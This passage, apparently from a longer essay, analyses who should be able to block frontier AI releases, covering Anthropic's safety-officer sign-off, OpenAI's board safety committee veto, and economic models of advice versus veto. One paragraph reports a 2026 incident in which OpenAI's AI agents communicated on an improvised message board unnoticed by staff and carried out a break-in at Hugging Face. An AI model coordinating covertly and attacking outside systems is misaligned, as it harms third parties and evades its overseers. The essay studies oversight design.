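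Williams and Freund concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though they worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change makes a refusal harder for the officer to defend. Previously, the officer only had to show that a model might have crossed a line and that the safeguards were missing. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the benefits do not justify the risk, and the chief executive may disagree in good faith. The second signature also matters more, because fewer of the policy's other provisions would stop a launch.

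Events in November 2026 show how much now depends on judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the closest equivalent threshold required security able to withstand state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, the promises to delay depend on what rivals have and on whether Anthropic concludes that a particular model has met the threshold.

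*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Because Amodei supported the pause, it does not show whether the officer could impose one that he opposed.

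### Why a signature might work where advice fails

The argument for a power to block starts from the premise that commercial pressure is greatest just before a launch. By then the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and each week of delay gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The premise seems right, although pressure also builds earlier, when a company signs contracts and plans its spending around a release. That is a reason to involve the officer in development decisions and contracts, as Anthropic does, because refusing a release is hardest just before the launch.

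Advice is also easiest to discount at that moment, because the losses from waiting are fairly definite, while the evidence of danger can usually be read favourably. An executive can proceed without answering an adviser's objection, but if the launch needs the adviser's signature, the executive has to answer it or change the plan. The signature requirement adds little at a company whose leader would always follow the advice anyway.

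Supporters also argue that a required signature forces the dispute into the open. At Anthropic, the chief executive cannot avoid the dispute, but other people may never hear of it. After the two signatories approve a Risk Report, they must send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust, but no clause requires them to report a refusal. Version 2.2 required them to inform both bodies before going ahead, which gave directors time to ask questions, but version 3.0 moved that notice to afterwards. The Trust might learn of a refusal from its regular briefings, and outsiders would notice if a Risk Report did not appear within the promised six months. A rule that every refusal goes to the board in writing within a few days would be much more reliable.

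If the premises hold, the right to block a release should belong to someone under less pressure to launch than the chief executive. A full-time safety officer fits that description better than a chief scientist does.

### Deadlock

Since the policy has no way to break a tie, two signatories who won't compromise could hold up a model indefinitely. This is usually tolerable for a release, because the model stays where it is and the delay gives both of them a reason to bargain. They could agree on interim measures that Version 2.2 suggested, such as blocking certain answers, substituting a weaker model in one domain or making automated monitoring more sensitive. Any of these might allow most of a launch to proceed.

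Deadlock is more dangerous when inaction is risky, as when a company needs to withdraw a faulty model. A better rule would require both signatures to release a model but only one to restrict it, a distinction that Anthropic's policy does not make. A company could also send any dispute that lasted more than two weeks to the board, with a written statement from each side. The officer could then delay a release and escalate the dispute but not block the release permanently, while the chief executive would have to convince the directors and could not just wear the officer down.

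### How much caution a second signature adds

Requiring a second signature will stop some harmless models as well as some dangerous ones, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models under review are dangerous, and each signatory wrongly approves a fifth of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses a tenth of the harmless ones. A chief executive deciding alone would release 20 dangerous models and hold back 90 harmless ones. If two signatories must both approve, and their mistakes are independent, the company would release only 4 dangerous models but hold back 171 harmless ones.

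The second signature has prevented 16 dangerous releases and caused 81 needless delays, or about five delays for each release prevented. If a delay costs $250 million, as in the earlier example of a three-month wait, the rule is worthwhile when the average dangerous release would do more than about $1.3 billion of harm.

The answer changes a great deal if dangerous models are rare. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the company would suffer about 560 needless delays for each dangerous release it prevented, and the average harm from such a release would have to exceed $140 billion to justify those delays. Excessive caution is therefore a good objection to a rule that covers every routine update, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only models near a danger threshold.

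The calculation also assumes that the signatories make different mistakes. If they read the same report, trust the same tests and always err together, the company releases 20 dangerous models and holds back 90 harmless ones, as it would with one signature. Critics from outside the drafting team can help the officer see what the chief executive has missed. Version 3.0 of the policy required separate internal reviewers, but version 3.4 only calls for the company to seek internal feedback. Outside reviewers, such as the evaluation group METR, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, can bring a different view. But under the policy they receive a report within a week of the board receiving it, and by then both signatories have normally approved it.

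### A term that the company cannot cut short

An officer who fears losing their job may approve a release that they should refuse. Outsiders then see signatures from both the officer and the chief executive, and assume that the two reached the same judgement independently. Such an officer can therefore give more false reassurance than an adviser whom everyone knows the chief executive can ignore.

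One proposal from online forum discussion is to appoint the officer for a fixed term that the company cannot cut short. Until the term ended, the chief executive would have to accept a refusal or persuade the officer to lift it. A renewable one-year term, like that of OpenAI's advisers, would give little protection. A non-renewable term of four or five years would give the officer no reason to become more agreeable near its end.

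Even such a term would need an exception for misconduct or incapacity, and someone other than the chief executive would have to decide when it applied. At Anthropic, the Trust is the obvious candidate, and it could also appoint the officer. An overcautious officer would be a harder problem, because four years of unreasonable refusals could ruin a company with faster rivals. The board could keep the power to overrule a particular refusal, with written reasons, but have no power to dismiss the officer.

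The term would also have to protect more than the officer's title. Kaplan could remain the Responsible Scaling Officer but lose his position as Chief Science Officer, so the proposal suits a full-time officer with a guaranteed budget better than an executive with two jobs. The board could also amend the policy so that fewer decisions need the officer's signature. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and a fixed term would give little protection unless any cut to the officer's powers had to wait until the term ended.

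## The case for giving the board the power to stop a release

Even a safety officer nobody can dismiss early has to work with the chief executive every day. Directors, however, can appoint and remove the chief executive. Under a third design, safety staff advise and executives decide, but directors who don't run the company can halt or reverse a release.

OpenAI's version relies on its board's Safety and Security Committee, whose powers are described in public agreements with two US states. Anthropic's board must approve certain Risk Reports. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

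### From recommendations to a power to halt

The committee began as another advisory body that could only make recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under the reform described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee gained authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording does not make clear whether the committee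 could order a delay alone.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. OpenAI's commercial arm is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the commercial company's directors and can replace them.

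### What the two states secured

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. This power matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to measure. A chatbot that damaged its users' mental health could pass all of them. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) quotes Kolter as including such effects among the committee's concerns.

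The memorandum also requires the commercial company to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Together, these powers amount to a binding veto. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

Neither California nor OpenAI can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The memorandum doesn't expressly require the attorney general's consent, but abolishing the power to halt releases would contradict OpenAI's promise that the committee will keep that power.

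The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same conditions, including the power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. It leaves out the approval contract, which OpenAI had to give to California's attorney general but does not seem to have published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers critical of the restructuring, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell which actions need the committee's approval. A launch date is both a commercial and a safety matter, so a narrow definition could leave the committee with much less power than the memorandum suggests.

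OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the memorandum by six months and still gives the chief executive the final decision, which the board can reverse. An employee who followed the framework would not learn that the committee has a right of approval.

### The committee's members and their other seats

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. Two more directors joined both boards in July. In September, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

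The committee appears to have five members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, while Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's and attend the commercial board's meetings without a vote. As the committee's chair, Kolter receives all the information the commercial directors regularly receive, and anything else they are told about safety and security.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI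 matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano's appointment may also satisfy a condition that both states set. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have two directors who do not sit on the commercial board, and he is the second, after Kolter. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director besides Kolter, which literally means someone already on the board in October 2025. The attorney general may well accept a newcomer, but taking an existing director off the commercial board would also have reduced the overlap between the boards, and appointing Christiano did not.

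### Approval before a launch and reversal after it

Prior approval keeps a model from shipping until the committee consents, whereas with later reversal the model ships on the executives' decision and the committee has to find out about a problem and act on it.

Whether directors must approve a release beforehand or can only reverse it matters when the evidence arrives late. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on day 30. The directors need two days to read the evidence, staff need three to answer their questions, and the directors need two more to meet and agree on conditions, so they must have a complete file by day 23. If staff finish the report on safeguards on day 27, the directors can't decide before day 34. The launch slips by four days if it needs their approval, but if they can only reverse a decision, the model launches on time and the public has used it for four days before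 they decide.

If the board must approve a release in advance, a late file delays the launch, so executives have a reason to finish it early. If the board can only reverse a decision to release, a late file means the directors lose their chance to prevent the launch, so executives who expect an objection have a reason to be slow.

The file also has to tell the directors the launch date and whether the company will publish the model's weights. It should include the test results with their margins of error, the evidence for each safeguard, and the safety staff's recommendation, along with any dissent from it, since the directors might otherwise not know what to ask. A board that doesn't know the launch date can't reverse the decision in time to prevent the release. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the company had released ChatGPT without first informing the board,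 according to California Insider.

Reversing a release can still prevent a good deal of harm. If the chance of a disaster were spread evenly over a model's first year, withdrawing the model after three weeks would avoid about 94% of the risk. The figure would be much lower if attackers rushed to use the model in its first days, and close to zero if the company had published the weights, which is why prior approval suits releases that nobody can undo. After three weeks, customers would also rely on the model, so withdrawing it would be more disruptive than delaying its release. But the directors would know things that no test could have revealed before launch, so reversal suits dangers that appear only in use.

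OpenAI's committee seems to have both powers, at least for major releases. In its 2024 reform, OpenAI promised members briefings only on major releases, so they might never see a small update that turned out to matter.

### Delays on record

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. On many other occasions, the committee had asked for more information or data before its "final review", which had also held a model back. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

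This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. The informal delays suggest that a review before launch is normal, since a question would be unlikely to delay a model that could ship without an answer. But Kolter didn't say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company lost by waiting. If the company agreed to both requests, nobody has yet seen what happens when the chief executive refuses. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they could easily give.

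Outsiders have learned little more from later releases. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that launch describes the tests and safeguards but doesn't mention the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. It isn't clear whether the committee had a part in that decision.

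### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors faced their hardest test before the committee existed. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

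Pressure from staff and investors brought Altman back within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. California Insider reported from the trial that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any staff who left with them. The offer made a mass departure much more believable, because staff who resigned would have somewhere to go together.

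The independent review attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but some former directors have also spoken of safety problems, and people still dispute the reasons. Either way, the board was not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode can't show whether directors could halt a release.

The failed dismissal of a chief executive in 2023 shows that directors can have an undisputed legal right and still lose when the people who build the product and the people who pay for it both oppose them. This matters for releases because a chief executive might defy a halt, and the directors' last resort would then be dismissal.

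A halt is much easier for employees to accept than the removal of a popular leader, though. They keep their jobs, and some may agree that the model needs more work. A delay of a few weeks would probably not provoke a revolt, but an indefinite block on the company's main product might, because it could threaten the value of everyone's shares. The memorandum gives directors some outside support that the 2023 board lacked, because California could take OpenAI to court for ignoring the committee, although a court could not stop researchers from resigning.

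### Legal duties and distance from the launch

The case for board power rests partly on the directors' legal duties. A non-profit's directors must serve its mission and are responsible for choosing and judging the chief executive. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness, to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was responding to assumed facts, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, but his answer describes a duty that an internal adviser does not have.

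On safety and security issues, an unusual rule in the charter of OpenAI's commercial company also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

The earlier invented example of a three-month delay shows how much this could matter. Someone who counted all the costs would delay once the chance of disaster exceeded 1 in 800. A director who had to ignore the company's lost profit would count only the $100 million in benefits that users would lose, and would delay once the chance exceeded 1 in 2,000.

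In practice, directors may find the profit hard to ignore. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the commercial company. That stake was worth about $130 billion, and it pays for the Foundation's charitable work. A director could argue that a profitable launch helps humanity by funding medical research. The rule seems to exclude that argument because the Foundation is a shareholder, but a well-meaning director might still find it persuasive.

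Supporters also value outside directors' distance from the launch, since these directors did not train the model or promise it to a customer and don't have to face a disappointed product team. This would help less at an ordinary company, where directors would generally be expected to protect shareholders' returns. Even at OpenAI the distance is limited. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Neither appears to sit on the committee, but both sit on the board it belongs to.

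### Part-time directors and second-hand information

The most practical objection is that directors have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, but a serious review may involve hundreds of pages of test results. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

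The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the commercial company to give the Foundation the staff and technical access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own analysts if the Foundation's directors insisted, but most of them also sit on the commercial board, which may make them reluctant to do so. Christiano's appointment also helps, because he can judge a technical argument without relying on the people who wrote it, though he is only one part-time director.

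A harder problem is that directors know mainly what management tells them. The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 is an example. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed in May that the company's AI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. After the break-in, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Executives could not have told the committee what they did not yet understand.

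OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. It is less clear what the committee knew beforehand. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

Defenders of the committee can reply that Kolter receives everything the commercial directors regularly see, but this adds little because management prepares that material too. They can also reply that the 2024 reform included a promise of regular contact between the committee and safety and security staff. That contact is more useful, especially if staff can speak without an executive in the room. OpenAI could go further by sending the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with any dissent attached, to the committee and the chief executive at the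 same time. The outside assessors who began a pilot at OpenAI in November could also inform the committee. Their protocols, which OpenAI published that month, include a section on oversight and dispute resolution. A right to take disputes straight to the committee would give the directors evidence that executives had not selected.

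## When advice works as well as a veto

Executives and directors who decide on a release usually know less about the model than the staff who tested it. Economists have long studied when people in that position should ask an expert for advice and when they should let the expert decide.

Suppose a new model's chance of causing serious harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, and only the safety body learns the figure. These chances are far too high for a real launch, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The body wants to block the model if the chance is above 0.10. Leadership would accept more risk and knows how cautious the body is, but the body tells it only "release" or "block".

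When the body says "block", leadership can infer that the chance lies between 0.10 and 0.30 and averages 0.20. If leadership tolerates a chance of up to 0.18, it follows the advice, and a veto would stop the same launches. If it tolerates up to 0.25, it ignores the advice and releases the model, even when the true chance is 0.28 and both sides would rather block, because it cannot tell whether the chance is 0.28 or 0.12.

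We can work out who gains from a veto by valuing each release at a party's tolerance for harm minus the model's chance of harm, and each blocked release at zero. Leadership that tolerates a 0.25 chance of harm and releases every model averages 0.10, because the average chance of harm is 0.15. Under a veto, only a third of models are released, and their average chance of harm is 0.05, so leadership's average falls to a third of 0.20, or 0.067. The safety body, which tolerates a 0.10 chance of harm, sees its average rise from −0.05 to 0.017.

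This leadership would not choose to grant a veto, but outsiders might want one. If the public tolerated a risk of 0.15, its average gain would be zero from a company that always released and 0.033 under the veto. If it tolerated 0.22, the veto would reduce its average gain from 0.07 to 0.057. The veto benefits the public only if it tolerates less than 0.20. The safety body's knowledge is therefore not enough to justify a veto, since a leadership with similar views would use that knowledge anyway. Supporters also have to believe that leadership accepts too much risk.

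### Why the warning is so vague

If leadership believed the exact figures the body reported, the body could get any model blocked by reporting 0.28, and it would want to do so whenever the true figure was above 0.10. Leadership would realize this and stop believing the figures. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes the general case. An expert whose aims differ from the decision-maker's, and whose claims nobody can check, ends up reporting only the broad range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

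*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) applies this reasoning to yes-or-no decisions. Its expert leans towards accepting projects, like a loan officer paid for each completed loan. A cautious safety body is the same case with the bias reversed. The paper proves that if a decision-maker with no information of their own finds the expert's recommendation worth following, asking for advice and handing over the decision lead to the same result. If it isn't worth following, the decision-maker does better to keep control.

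They also found that a strongly biased expert would gain by committing in advance to a milder standard. In the example, the safety body could promise to say "block" only when the risk is above 0.22. The risk would then average 0.26 when it said "block", so even a leadership that tolerates 0.25 would follow the advice. Leadership's average payoff would rise slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103, and the body's would rise from −0.05 to −0.007.

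The body would find this promise hard to keep, because at 0.15 it would still want to say "block", and leadership would believe it. Score thresholds set before testing begins, like OpenAI's, should help because they make it harder for the body to adjust its standard to the case. A requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk helps much less.

### Decisions with more than two answers

Many disputes about a launch concern how long to wait or how strict a filter should be. Suppose leadership's ideal delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 weeks. Only the safety body knows the figure, and it always wants one week more. Leadership's loss is the square of the difference, in weeks, between the actual delay and leadership's ideal.

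By Sobel and Crawford's method, the most informative advice the body can credibly give is "short" if the ideal delay is under three weeks and "long" otherwise. Leadership responds with the midpoints of those ranges, 1.5 weeks and 6.5 weeks. When the ideal is exactly three weeks, the body wants four, which is 2.5 weeks from either response, so it has no reason to misreport. Leadership's average loss is about 3.1. If leadership let the body set the delay, every delay would be a week too long, but the loss would be only 1.

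Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that handing over the decision beats asking for advice unless the conflict is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, handing over the decision is better until the body wants nearly three extra weeks. Garfagnini and colleagues explain that yes-or-no decisions are different because the decision-maker can't partly correct for the expert's bias, as they could on a sliding scale, where they would lose only information. Leadership may therefore gain more from letting a safety body set the details of the safeguards than from letting it decide on the release.

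Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. Because that veto belongs to the less informed side, the finding counts against a chief executive keeping the last word on a safety body's plan, but has little bearing on a safety body's power to stop a launch.

A veto can still do some good when its holder is less informed than the people making proposals. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) models a better-informed agent who proposes projects that someone else can refuse. The veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to drop poor proposals before making them. Product teams might likewise abandon a doubtful launch because they expect the safety body to refuse it, an effect that a count of refusals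 would miss.

### The effort to find out

In these examples, the safety body knows the risk without having to investigate it. In practice, it has to run studies, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how the right to decide affects that effort. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, and each is more likely to learn which is best if they put in more effort. A superior who learns nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. A superior who does learn which project is best for her chooses that one.

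A safety body has less reason to study a question if leadership can overrule it. Suppose leadership has a 50% chance of reaching its own firm view, and the body gets a benefit of 100 when its preferred choice prevails and 60 on average when leadership's does. Discovering the answer raises the body's expected benefit from 30 to 80 if leadership can overrule it, and from 30 to 100 if leadership cannot. The gain is 70 instead of 50, so in this example formal power gives the body 40% more reason to do the study. A one-way veto would presumably add less, since it protects only a decision to refuse release.

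Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that give a subordinate real authority. Superiors who oversee too much, or have to decide quickly, approve more of what reaches them. At an AI company this could favour the safety body, but a hurried chief executive might just as easily approve the product team's launch plan. A superior who finds it difficult or expensive to reverse a decision will do so only when the loss from letting it stand is large. Much the same is true of a board that reviews a launch after it has happened.

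Their analysis also complicates the argument that people speak more freely to someone who cannot block a launch. A subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information that would help the superior investigate, because a well-informed superior overrules more often. For the same reason, an advisory safety body might be slow to tell an executive which of its findings are easiest to challenge.

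One argument for advice over a veto is that an expert who has to persuade someone needs to learn what that person cares about. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, describe an expert who chooses how much to learn about his own interests and how much about the decision-maker's. If he has the power to decide, his research is "completely selfish". Deimen and Szalay (2017) identify conditions under which the need to persuade leads the expert to gather information equally useful to both, and advice then works better than delegation. A safety body with a veto might study only how a model could cause harm, while an advisory one would also have to learn what a delay would cost and which cheaper safeguards might work.

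Leaders may also benefit from a safety body that is slightly more cautious than they are. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) found that, for some costs of gathering information, a decision-maker prefers to delegate to a slightly biased agent rather than an unbiased one. The best rule in the paper's model also bars the agent from choices near the one he would have favoured before investigating. If a safety body's standard answer is "wait three months", a company could apply this rule by refusing to accept that answer. The body would then need evidence for a shorter or longer delay.

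### Two signatures and shared mistakes

Joint approval adds nothing if both signatories always make the same mistakes, as the earlier calculation showed. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines individual errors. Suppose two reviewers each pass 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, they pass 1% of unsafe models and 81% of safe ones. If either approval is enough, they pass 19% and 99%. An executive who can take a refused launch to a second, equally careful council needs only one approval, so the weaker protection applies.

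Two reviewers at the same company probably share some mistakes but not all. Suppose that 5% of unsafe models pass because of a flaw in the tests that neither reviewer can see, and that the rest of each reviewer's mistakes are independent. Two signatures then let through 5.3% of unsafe models, rather than the 1% they would let through if all the mistakes were independent. A third signature would lower this only to about 5.0%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%. A different test, designed by other people, could bring it below 5% by catching some of the models that pass because of the flaw.

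Reviewers may also share weaknesses because the same person chose them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. If the chief executive picks the safety officer, the quality of the officer may depend on that of the chief executive. A poor chief executive may pick an officer with the same blind spots, and the second signature will then be weakest at the company that most needs it.

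In their 1986 analysis of organisations, Sah and Stiglitz treated each reviewer's behaviour as fixed, as Garfagnini and colleagues point out. Real reviewers may relax when they know someone else is checking. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, a wrong release is as bad as a wrong refusal, and each reviewer sees a private score from 0 to 1 that tends to be higher for safe models. The percentages below use the score distribution from Garfagnini and colleagues' main example.

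| | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who approves above 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| Two reviewers, both still using 0.50 | 6% | 56% |
| Two reviewers, who each adjust to 0.33 | 20% | 79% |
| Two reviewers using 0.33 who in fact see the same score | 44% | 89% |

The reviewers have good reason to lower their standard, because one reviewer's approval matters only if the other has also approved, and the other's approval is evidence that the model is safe. If they have separate evidence, the company does better on both counts than it would with one reviewer, though it gains much less protection than multiplying single-reviewer error rates would suggest. If they unknowingly rely on the same evidence, each counts on an independent check that never took place, and the company releases dangerous models far more often than it would with a single reviewer.

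Garfagnini and colleagues also proved that a decision-maker with some information does better by hearing a biased expert's recommendation and then deciding alone than by holding a vote in which both must approve. In their voting model, the two don't talk before voting. Signatories who discuss the evidence and its weaknesses before they sign should recover some of the loss. But each may also check less. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of an investigation, each can be tempted to leave the work to the others.

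### When leadership can check the evidence

A safety body can usually show executives evidence for its advice, such as test results or a transcript in which the model explains a dangerous procedure. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes theories of this situation, in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it, from theories in which experts can say anything without penalty.

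Suppose the safety body can prove the exact chance of harm, and leadership knows this. The body will show any figure above leadership's tolerance, because that stops the launch. If the body withholds the figure, leadership can infer that the risk is one it would accept. Leadership therefore always learns enough to make the choice it prefers. The table gives the average value to leadership first and to the safety body second.

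| | Leadership tolerates 0.18 | Leadership tolerates 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Always releases | 0.030 / −0.050 | 0.100 / −0.050 |
| Hears advice it cannot check | 0.043 / 0.017 | 0.100 / −0.050 |
| Sees proof of the figure | 0.054 / 0.006 | 0.104 / −0.021 |
| Faces a binding veto | 0.043 / 0.017 | 0.067 / 0.017 |

Proof helps both sides when leadership tolerates a 0.25 chance of harm, because it stops launches that both consider too dangerous. But it hurts the safety body when leadership tolerates 0.18. Without proof, leadership blocked everything above 0.10 because it could not tell moderate risks from severe ones. With proof, it can, so it releases models with a chance of harm between 0.10 and 0.18. A veto would now change the outcome, though it added nothing when leadership had to trust the body.

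Real evidence falls between proof and bare assertion. Executives can check that a model answered a question, but they can't as easily check how much the answer would help a terrorist. For that they still have to rely on the safety body's judgement, so the older theory remains relevant however many transcripts the body supplies.

People may also be more honest than that theory assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to choose one of three projects and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both earned most from the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's best project paid the worker 120 and the manager 10. The manager could ask the worker for a message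 or let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some projects first.

In the experiment, workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched their managers' and distorted it when they conflicted. Their messages were still more informative than the simplest theories predict, and managers often kept the decision for themselves. The researchers suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to give even strategic workers a reason to keep their messages informative. An executive may likewise learn a good deal from safety staff on most launches, but the experiment gives less reason to expect this on the few where the two sides disagree. The workers also knew the facts for certain, which safety staff rarely do.

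### Resignations, reputations and promises

Safety staff can also make an override damaging to leadership. In the first example, a leadership that tolerates 0.25 expects to gain only 0.05 by releasing a model after a "block". If it would lose more than that through departures or bad publicity, it will follow every warning, and advice will work as well as a veto. A duty to publish overrides could increase the loss enough to change leadership's decision when the two sides' tolerances are fairly close, but if leadership tolerated 0.40, the loss would have to exceed 0.20.

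Resigning can also make a warning more believable, because the person who resigns loses something by doing so. Suppose this loss is 0.12 on the same scale. If a resignation would stop the launch, safety staff would resign only when the chance of harm was more than 0.12 above their own limit, or above 0.22. The average chance of harm when they resigned would then be 0.26, and a leadership that tolerates 0.25 would call off the launch. This solves the problem of the promise that the body could not keep, but the company loses its safety staff each time.

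Repeated decisions offer an easier solution. A body that warns only above 0.22 will object to about 27% of models, while one that warns above 0.10 will object to 67%. Over ten reviews, that is roughly three objections against seven, so leadership can get some idea of the body's standard without learning whether a particular warning was right. That is useful because no one can observe what a blocked model would have done. The method would be less reliable at a real company, where each model may be more dangerous than the last, so more warnings could simply reflect more risk.

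Leaders can also build a reputation for restraint. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who overrules subordinates only on important matters, so that they keep taking the initiative on the rest. This could help a safety body on smaller releases, but an executive may consider the biggest launches important enough to overrule its advice.

A veto that leadership grants may be little more than a promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, model organisations in which a boss cannot formally give away the right to decide and can only let subordinates use it informally. Dessein and Holden (2021) study leaders who enjoy making decisions and cannot be forced by contract to delegate, and conclude that the hoarding of decisions is especially severe at the top of a hierarchy.

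In the first example, a leadership that tolerates 0.18 has no reason to break such a promise, because it would follow the advice anyway. A leadership that tolerates 0.25 gains by breaking it, unless it values the extra research that a veto encourages or fears losing its staff's trust. A veto that depends on the chief executive's goodwill is therefore likely to last longest where it makes the least difference. For a veto to hold where it does make a difference, someone outside the chief executive's control, such as an independent board or a court, must be able to enforce it.

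## Whether leaders follow safety advice when it is costly

If leaders follow safety advice even when they would rather not, a safety body hardly needs a veto. To check whether they do, an outsider needs to know what the advisers recommended, what the leaders decided and what the company gave up as a result. It also helps to know what the leaders would have done without the advice. OpenAI's documents provide some of this information for three large safety decisions it made in August and September 2026.

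### The August pause

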